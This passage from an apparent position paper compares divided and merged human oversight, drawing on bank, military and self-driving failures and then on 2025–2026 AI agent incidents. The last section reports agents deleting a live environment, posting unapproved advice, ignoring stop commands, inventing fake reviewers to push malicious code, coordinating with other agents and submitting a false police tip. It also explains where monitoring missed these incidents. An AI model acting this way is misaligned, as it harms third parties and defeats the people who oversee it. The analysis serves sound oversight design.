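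This position paper relies heavily on research about other kinds of automation and doesn't test whether a separate approver catches more than a user does. Hossain and colleagues' study offers a hint that one might, because its volunteers' only job was reviewing. They stopped 45 per cent of harmful requests with only a short description to go on, compared with 13.6 per cent for Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people generally miss more of what they rarely see. A fair test would give users and separate approvers the same rare dangerous commands.

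A separate approver may also disagree with the user about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The person accountable for the result should probably decide in advance which risks are acceptable, so that approval doesn't depend on which approver is on duty.

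### Separate reviewers with twice as much to read

Software companies already separate some of these jobs. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement at a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal in about ten months, and by then about 90 per cent of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI.

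The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Software took over much of the reading, as in the Swedish screening trial, but here no controlled trial showed that it caught as much as human reviewers did.

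The percentages make the reviewers look less diligent than they were. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer went on writing about three commented reviews a month and approved twice as many pull requests without comment. Meanwhile, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and the extra work went through without it. (A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, so comments are only a rough guide.)

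He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or much of the earlier review had caught little. Neither measure would detect undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The study also covered only one company, which had no limit on its AI spending, and did not compare it with a similar firm.

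The pattern may be common, though. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and only about 16 per cent had a recorded review by a person, although maintainers may read a change without recording a review.

Appointing a separate approver therefore doesn't prevent approval fatigue if the agents' output grows faster than the time approvers have to review it. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a human reviewer.

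## Control failures in organisations that divided or merged roles

Official inquiries and court cases show how trained people behaved when mistakes had real consequences, and often who knew what and when. Most of the best-documented failures of divided or merged oversight come from banks and armed forces. The case most similar to overseeing AI agents is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, because it involved a person overseeing a self-driving car.

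### Merged roles at a bank and in a test car

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore subsidiary, lost £827 million. Leeson was the subsidiary's general manager and head trader, and he also ran the back office that processed the paperwork for his trades. Barings had authorised him to make low-risk trades that profited from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead he bet on where the markets would go and hid his losses in secret accounts.

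Leeson was in the position of the wholesaler's clerk who does all five jobs. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and that the bank had failed to act on this (Hansard, 1995).

Appointing a separate back-office manager soon after the auditors reviewed the subsidiary in August 1994 might have saved Barings, provided that this person found the secret accounts and managers in London listened. At the end of that year, the hidden losses stood at just over £200 million, and the bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses then, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Eight weeks later, the losses had reached £827 million.

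Head office in London sent Leeson cash to cover his losses without independently checking his requests. Managers there seem to have thought they were lending the money to clients, but they didn't ask why the loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. According to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, another part of the group received daily details of the payments that the exchange demanded on his trades. In November 1994 the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, suggested another visit to Singapore, but it had not taken place by January, when he stressed its importance again. According to the inquiry, as quoted in The Independent, his concerns reached the head of treasury and risk in a note of 11 January 1995.

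Barings therefore had divided oversight as well as a trader with merged roles. Auditors and the treasurer acted as observers, and a relay carried at least one warning upwards, but the people who approved the funding kept sending it. Leeson nominally reported to several managers, but there was no outcome owner. Clarke told Parliament that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994. Some of those who might have questioned him also had a reason not to, because the draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses.

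A judge later disqualified three directors from running companies for four to six years, according to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*. They had argued over how much a director can leave to others, and the judge held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise it. By the same reasoning, a head of infrastructure who leaves approvals to two administrators would still have to understand what the AI agent does and check how the administrators decide.

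Uber's self-driving unit merged two roles in the autumn of 2017. Until then, two people rode in each of its test cars. One sat behind the wheel, watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and noted unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Uber said the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

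About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency unless braking could prevent the crash altogether. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. That left the operator as the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

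The NTSB concluded that Uber removed a layer of safety when it removed the second operator from its cars, because a second person might have spotted the danger and would have reminded the first to pay attention. The reminder may have mattered more. A second operator entering notes on a laptop could easily have missed the pedestrian too, but few people would stream a show for a whole trip beside a colleague who could report them. Uber encouraged operators to report each other's violations, but this is hard when each operator works alone in a separate car.

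Supervisors could have used the camera facing the operator in each car to do part of the colleague's job, but they rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had already reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviewers identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. In the Berlin experiments, people who expected individual feedback kept checking, but this operator had little reason to expect any.

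Uber had also merged roles in management, where its head of operations served as safety manager without experience in safety management. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed the company's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits the case only in part. The operator could have stopped the car and chose to watch a show, but Uber had made her the final safeguard in a task that the NTSB says people do very badly.

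When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two operators. Uber had also installed a camera system that alerted a supervisor when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, set up a separate safety department, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its improved software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. With so many changes at once, the cars' later record can't show how much the second operator contributed.

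### Many watchers and a changing message

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A US-led coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone there, and an AWACS radar plane watched the area and directed the coalition's aircraft.

The controllers in the radar plane were both observers and relays, because the fighter pilots depended on them for news of friendly aircraft. The National Interest's *Tragedy* explains that this news never came because the day's flight orders had no detailed information about the helicopters for the controller to pass on. The lead pilot saw two helicopters and took them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement on the type. The leader then, in effect,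 approved the attack himself.

The controllers on the radar plane heard the pilots call the helicopters Hinds and could have spoken up. *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* records what three officers on the plane later told investigators. Asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, the mission crew commander said he didn't know. The officer who supervised the controllers replied, "No one is responsible." A third officer, aboard to represent the operation's commanders, said he "did nothing" after the pilots' call.

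Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* explains the shootdown at several levels. The pilots saw what they expected to see, since nobody had told them that friendly helicopters were there. To explain why the radar crew didn't intervene, Snook draws on Darley and Latané's work on bystanders. Several people could have acted, and each could assume that the helicopters were somebody else's responsibility.

At the level of the whole organisation, Snook describes "practical drift". The operation had run for three years with little trouble, and each unit had gradually replaced the written procedures with habits that suited its own work. The helicopter crews, for instance, stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. These habits caused no problems until the units suddenly had to rely on each other. The radar crew was formally responsible for monitoring the helicopters but had come to believe that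 it wasn't.

Drift could affect the oversight of an AI agent in the same way. A company might decide that an engineer will read the agent's log before every deletion. After three uneventful months, the engineer might read it only when something seems odd, without anyone having decided to remove the check. The administrator would still approve deletions, believing that somebody had read the log.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, puts less weight on the crew's psychology and traces the accident to inadequate control at each level of the organisation. On this view, commanders should have been able to tell that their units no longer followed the plan. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Naming one controller for the helicopters might have solved the problem if it was mainly diffusion of responsibility,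 but if commanders no longer knew what their units were doing, that controller might have gradually departed from the plan like everyone else.

Nobody was clearly answerable afterwards either, which makes the case a plain example of Thompson's problem of many hands. Snook writes that almost two years of investigation, with nearly unlimited resources, identified no culprit. The Air Force reprimanded several people but took only the controllers' supervisor to trial, and US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks* lists a newspaper report of his acquittal in June 1995.

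Unlike in the Black Hawk case, the crucial information was passed on before the air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, but it changed along the way. US helicopters fired on three vehicles that the military took for an insurgent convoy. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, according to the US military's announcement on its media service, DVIDS. The strike killed as many as 23 of them and wounded 12 others.

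The crew of a Predator drone followed the vehicles by video from an air base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew their interpretations. An air controller linked the crew to the ground commander, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) describes. The commander, whose Special Forces troops were about seven miles from the convoy, ordered the attack.

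The Florida analysts reported at one point that they could see children, but the commander heard them described as "adolescents". The official investigation, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*, found that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blamed the command posts that should have helped the commander for not giving him the evidence and analysis he needed, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

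The drone crew both watched the convoy and passed on what the analysts saw, and their own view of the convoy influenced the messages. The air controller wasn't neutral either. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Geographical Imaginations' reconstruction from the investigators' interviews, he stresses over the radio that they need a positive identification "to start dropping". People looking for a reason to act will probably emphasise doubts less than confirmations when they pass them on.

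Adding observers didn't help. Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes* reports that the analysts' commander in Florida was worried enough to double the number of people in every position. More people then watched the video, but their reports still had to go through the same drone crew. Lack of time wasn't the problem either, since the crews followed the vehicles for hours. A direct line from the analysts to the ground commander might have helped more than additional analysts. The equivalent for an AI agent is to attach the relevant log lines to every warning, so that the administrator can read what the engineer saw as well as the shift lead's version.

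Information also moved slowly after the strike. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although drone video showed women and children at the scene. Four officers received career-damaging reprimands, and two junior officers received letters of admonishment. Unlike in the Black Hawk case, the military held people responsible for the result, but only after a general had spent weeks reconstructing who had told what to whom.

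In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses the strike to question whether reducing breaches of the laws of war is the key to protecting civilians. Similarly, a company can follow its approval procedure for every deletion and still lose the database if the procedure allows a warning to be weakened before it reaches the approver.

### Several approvals and one mistake

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software, Flexcube, let staff complete this transaction only by entering it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then diverting the principal to an account inside the bank.

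Citibank required one person to enter the payment, another to check it, and a senior manager to give final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields on the form, but all three people believed that one field was enough. So Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million, most of it by mistake and out of its own funds.

The software warned that money was about to leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning fitted both the correct payment and the wrong one. A warning that showed the amount would probably have stopped any of the three.

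The redundant check had a common-mode failure because all three people held the same false belief. A blind check would not have helped, because each of them could make the mistake without seeing a colleague's verdict. Citibank noticed the error the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A court ruled for the lenders in 2021, and an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022. According to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), the bank then settled with all ten of those lenders.

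In February 2025, thieves took about $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving the people who approved a transfer. Bybit required several people to sign transfers from the affected wallet, so corrupting or impersonating one signer would not have been enough. The thieves instead tampered with the approval screen, which an outside company supplied. Staff approved what looked like a legitimate, routine transfer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers saw the same false display, as reported in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*.

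The signers could have checked the transfer on the separate device that held their signing keys, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved it without verifying its full details there. If even one of them had checked there and understood what the device showed, the requirement for several signatures could have worked as intended. An organisation could assign this check to one named person, so that at least one approval doesn't depend on the shared screen, but as with the radar crew, the others might then check even less.

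A different kind of information rescued Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, in April 2024. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Four small payments had got stuck in its systems, and technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the transaction before the bank processed it and also missed the error.

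A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances ninety minutes after the credit appeared in the accounts. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee may have been no more careful than the other two, who were looking at a payment screen cluttered with zeros. The third was looking at balances, where an extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook. Because the error was so large, we can't learn much from this case about whether anyone would have noticed an extra $28,000. But it illustrates the advantage of a checker who, like the wholesaler's controller, has a separate source of information.

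The bank also had time to correct the error, because it could still reverse an entry in its own ledger after 90 minutes, whereas the Revlon payment had left the bank before anybody noticed. A company can give itself similar time with an AI agent by making the agent's delete command hide the storage volume at once but erase it only after 24 hours. An employee who noticed within that time that bookings had stopped arriving could restore the volume, even if everyone who approved the deletion had been wrong.

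### The failures compared

The table groups the cases by type of failure. The last column is a judgement about which changes are likely to have helped.

| Type of failure | Case | Where control broke down | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person holds conflicting duties | Barings, 1995 | Leeson processed his own trades, and London funded them without checking | A back-office manager who reported to London and not to Leeson |
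| One person watches alone, without supervision | Uber, 2018 | The operator watched her phone, and nobody reviewed her recordings | A colleague in the car, or live monitoring of her attention |
| Several people watch, but none feels obliged to act | Black Hawks, 1994 | The radar crew stayed silent when the pilots misidentified the helicopters | One controller with clear responsibility for helicopters |
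| A report changes as people pass it on | Uruzgan, 2010 | The drone crew played down signs of civilians | Direct contact between the analysts and the commander |
| Approvers share a false belief | Citibank, 2020 | All three people misunderstood the same form | A display of the total about to leave the bank |
| Approvers rely on the same false display | Bybit, 2025 | The signers trusted a screen that thieves had altered | A check of the details on a separate device |
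| Approvers miss an error that a later check catches | Citigroup, 2024 | Two employees missed the extra zeros | Fewer manual entries; the check on balances worked |

More people in the same position would probably have made little difference in several of these cases. A fourth approver at Citibank would have used the same form, probably with the same training. The analysts in Florida did get reinforcements, and the strike still went ahead. Uber is the clearest exception, because a second person in the car would have seen the phone as well as the road.

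The time available to intervene also matters. In Tempe the operator had seconds, so only someone who could brake or shout immediately could have helped. Managers in London had more than two years to question Leeson, and the drone crew had hours to pass on a report of children. Oversight failed in those two cases for reasons other than delay, so merging roles to save time would not have addressed the cause.

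### Cases without an inquiry

The number of rows doesn't establish that dividing roles fails more often than merging them, because investigators study failures, and nobody opens an inquiry into a payment that an approver stopped. This is selection bias, which arises when the cases people examine differ systematically from those they don't.

Suppose that two banks each prepare 1,000 mistaken payments. The first has a single approver, who stops 900 of them. The second requires three approvers, who together stop 999, so it lets through one mistaken payment while the first lets through 100. Investigators looking into that one payment will find that all three approvers reviewed it and missed the mistake, since it would have been stopped if any of them had noticed. A reader of their findings might wrongly conclude that requiring three approvals is worthless.

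Investigators tend to recommend whatever the organisation lacked. An inquiry at a bank where nobody checked the only approver will naturally recommend a second approver. Investigators ask for separation after a failure with merged roles, and for clearer responsibility after a failure with divided roles. Both recommendations may be sensible, but neither rests on a comparison of how often the two arrangements fail.

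The Citigroup case suggests that many control failures stay hidden. Gandel and Franklin report that the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money. They describe only one of these in enough detail to show how staff caught it. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public record of which checks worked. The Revlon error is well documented partly by chance. If the lenders had returned the money, there would have been no trial, and the details of who approved what might have stayed inside the bank.

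Whether a weak arrangement attracts attention also depends on luck. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* suggests that people might have seen Leeson as a hero if the Japanese share index had risen. He would still have both traded and run the back office, and London would still have sent him money without checking, but there would have been no collapse to investigate. Presumably other traders had the same freedom in those years and happened to make a profit.

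The £300 million in unexplained loans is a more obvious warning in hindsight than it was at the time. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that even Leeson's authorised business involved huge positions and large transfers of cash, which helped to hide the unauthorised trades. Clarke, who severely criticised the bank's managers, reminded Parliament that everyone now had the benefit of hindsight and that it had never crossed the managers' minds that they were part of something so large.

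The same facts can also support different explanations. When Barings collapsed, Clarke blamed one rogue trader, but by July he was listing failures by managers, auditors and regulators. Snook's book has become a template for explaining later accidents. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. That same month, long before a full inquiry could have established what happened aboard the ship, the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compared the incident with the shootdown Snook studied.

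Even careful investigators lack some of the facts. The official inquiry into Barings could not obtain all the documents it wanted from Singapore, and Leeson declined to co-operate, so it never established whether he had acted alone. In Tempe, the operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but data from the tablet and her phone records contradicted her. An inquiry that has only people's memories to rely on may fail to correct a mistaken account of who was watching.

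The hardest problem in comparing these arrangements is that each organisation had only one when it failed. Somebody else running the back office in Singapore might have exposed Leeson within a week, but as general manager Leeson could have pressured a junior colleague to stay quiet. A single controller in charge of every aircraft over northern Iraq might have connected the helicopters with the pilots' call, or might have been too busy to hear it. At Citibank, one approver with the same false belief would have sent the same $900 million, so the other two made no difference that day, though they may have prevented several errors earlier that year.

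A case can still show that a failure is possible. Before Uruzgan, a manager might have doubted that professionals would change a report of children to one of adolescents when lives were at stake. A company could test whether its own staff make similar changes by planting a problem in an agent's log, showing it to an observer, and comparing what the observer writes down with what the administrator reads an hour later.

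## Incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Most AI agent failures so far have not had an outside inquiry as thorough as the NTSB's. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from the organisations that ran the agents, which have reputations to protect. Like the older cases, these incidents are subject to selection bias.

### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* links the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran in.

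Amazon employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally have required it.

Amazon called the outage a user error caused by a misconfigured role, and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that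 Kiro had deleted an environment.

Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper's sources linked to an older Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times also reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in an internal system.

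The accounts are easier to reconcile on oversight. An engineer whose role has too many permissions can make a change that ought to need a colleague's consent, and so can an agent that shares those permissions. Neither account establishes whether Kiro asked the engineer before it deleted anything. The engineer may have approved the deletion, in which case the only approver failed, or may have switched the prompts off, in which case there was no approver. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which makes it a little more likely that the prompts were off.

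A second approver would probably have questioned a request to delete a live environment if the request plainly said that. They would have been less likely to question it if it mentioned only fixing a fault, and Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even when they could see the command. A role with fewer permissions would have stopped the deletion without relying on anyone's attention. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in live systems.

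Amazon's remedy added a second person by requiring peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the peer approves access in advance instead of reviewing each command, only the engineer could object to a deletion like Kiro's.

No public figures seem to show how well peer review at AWS has worked since. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents, prepared for a meeting about outages, that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times treats the AWS incidents as separate from the ones behind that meeting, so the documents don't show that peer review failed. A year without another AI-related outage wouldn't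 show that it had worked either, because Amazon admits to only one before the rule. It would be more useful to know how many requests the peers refused and how long their reviews took.

Amazon's top security engineer doubts this kind of remedy, arguing that human approval of AI breaks down because people are inconsistent, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026).

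Amazon has since revised its guideline for software engineers to stress the outcome of their work over the tools they use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). This suggests that an engineer who hands a job to an agent is still responsible for the result. That is fair if the engineer controls what the agent can do. But if somebody else had set up the misconfigured role in December, blaming "user error" would make the engineer what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

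### How Meta's agent skipped the relay

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal communications and an incident report that The Information saw. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data (The Decoder, *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*).

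Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

The engineer should have relayed the agent's answers to the forum and approved anything the agent posted there. Normally the engineer would have read the answer, decided whether to share it and perhaps warned readers about the parts that needed checking. Instead, the agent posted its answer directly to people who had not asked it anything and could not see how it had reached that answer.

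The post was labeled as AI-generated, but the label didn't show whether anyone had checked the advice. At a company where people often share AI answers after reading them, a colleague could easily assume that the engineer had read this one.

Restoring the relay might not have been enough. The engineer may have asked the agent because the question was hard, and if so, the bad advice could have looked sensible to them too. A better safeguard might have been to require approval of the second employee's change from someone who looks after the affected systems. That person could have judged what the change would do, whoever had suggested it. If Meta already required such approval, the approver missed the problem as well.

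This incident also differs from the one at Amazon because a person, not the agent, made the damaging change, so removing the agent's access to sensitive systems would not have prevented it. A company listing the actions for which its agents need consent will probably think of deletions and payments before forum posts, but advice can do as much damage as a command if a person with the right permissions follows it.

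The agent should have needed the engineer's consent to post, but the software evidently let it post without that consent. The approval was therefore not a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and telling an agent to wait does not create one, because the agent can ignore the instruction. In February, Summer Yue, who leads safety work in Meta's AI division, described how an agent built with OpenClaw, a similar tool, had deleted emails despite clear instructions not to and ignored commands to stop. A simple way to restore the engineer's role would be to let the agent save drafts that only the engineer can post. Meta does not appear to have said publicly what it changed.

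### A reviewer who did not exist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a different weakness in July 2026. It had run a cyber-security challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people and organisations.

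In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It presented one of them as an independent reviewer who had checked the code, according to the technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The maintainer refused the change.

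If a project requires two reviewers to approve each change, and each reviewer independently misses one malicious change in ten, one in 100 gets through. If the person submitting a malicious change secretly controls one of the reviewers, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single reviewer, but the log still shows two approvals. Even more could get through if the genuine reviewer sees the false approval and checks less carefully, as some second checkers did in the Berlin experiments when they trusted the first.

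So an extra reviewer should count only after somebody has verified that the reviewer is a real person other than the author, and that the author doesn't control them. Companies can verify this more easily because they issue their employees' accounts, but they would lose that advantage if an agent could create accounts or use a colleague's login. Assigning reviewers at random from the company's staff would prevent an author from using an invented reviewer, and it also makes collusion harder.

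Genuine reviewers did help. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Anyone could comment on the change, but only a maintainer could accept it, so the invented reviewer could influence the decision but had no formal power over it. If two favourable comments had been enough for acceptance, the agent could have supplied both. AISI nevertheless warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

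AI reviewers need the same scrutiny. During the tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind. A company that has one agent review another's work can't assume the two are independent just because it started them separately.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice them until 28 July, when its security team's general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. The security team was separate from the people running the test, so dividing the roles did help. But nobody was assigned to watch the agents as they worked. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again* that the lack of monitoring was the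 common failure in this and other recent incidents.

A live observer would probably have stopped the agent sooner, though one person could hardly have read every step of so many runs. AISI is therefore introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. It is also adding finer controls on network traffic and checks that each task can be solved as intended, because a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe their task could not be. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

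AISI also says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Extra approvers for individual runs would not have corrected this if they had all relied on the same old judgement, but an outcome owner could have if the job included reconsidering the agents' access with each new model.

AISI cautions that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and that it can't be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. The incident shows that an agent can invent a reviewer, but not how often agents would do so in ordinary use.

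### A false tip to the police

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its automated task involved making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips, which the model filled in and submitted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

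The police website marked a false tip from Anthropic's Claude as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Most of that delay passed before Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account, so a quicker relay could have saved at most ten days. The police could not easily have served as a backup by alerting Anthropic, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty and nothing in the message pointed to the company.

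It seems that nobody was watching this task closely enough to notice the form when the model submitted it. Anthropic also found some earlier incidents only afterwards. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, for cases in which a model had reached real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident that dated from January.

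METR's involvement helped expose a gap before METR had read the missing transcripts. People preparing records for someone else have a reason to check whether the records are complete. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had its own model review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. No human team could read that many, but a search after the event can only find harm that has already happened.

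All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Because the work was divided between two organisations, neither had an effective check on whether the simulation was cut off from the internet.

Anthropic answered publicly for the false tip and the other actions it reported in October. The company says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, and that the actions had minimal real-world impact. It is less clear who inside the company was responsible for the tip. One person may have written the instructions, another may have decided to run the task on live websites, and a third may have had the job of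 reviewing the transcripts. If so, the tip is another example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

An approver who saw the form before the model submitted it would very likely have refused, because it concerned a real homicide. But a task that visits random web pages could produce many forms, and approving them one by one would soon become tiring. A second person would probably have been more useful reading the instructions before the task began and asking what the model should do when it found a form, since that one question could have covered every page.

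Better instructions would not have fully solved the problem. Fortune describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic says that in most of the cases it reported, the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. In both incidents, software that blocked submissions would have been safer than an instruction not to submit.

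A user's presence did not guarantee good oversight either. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 got into a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The researcher was presumably closer to the work than anyone overseeing an automated test, but also wanted the results.

Anthropic had already strengthened its monitoring when it found the tip. At the end of August, it announced an automated check that looks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent therefore can't continue the task while the person takes time to respond. But the check might not have stopped the false tip, because that task was supposed to use the internet.

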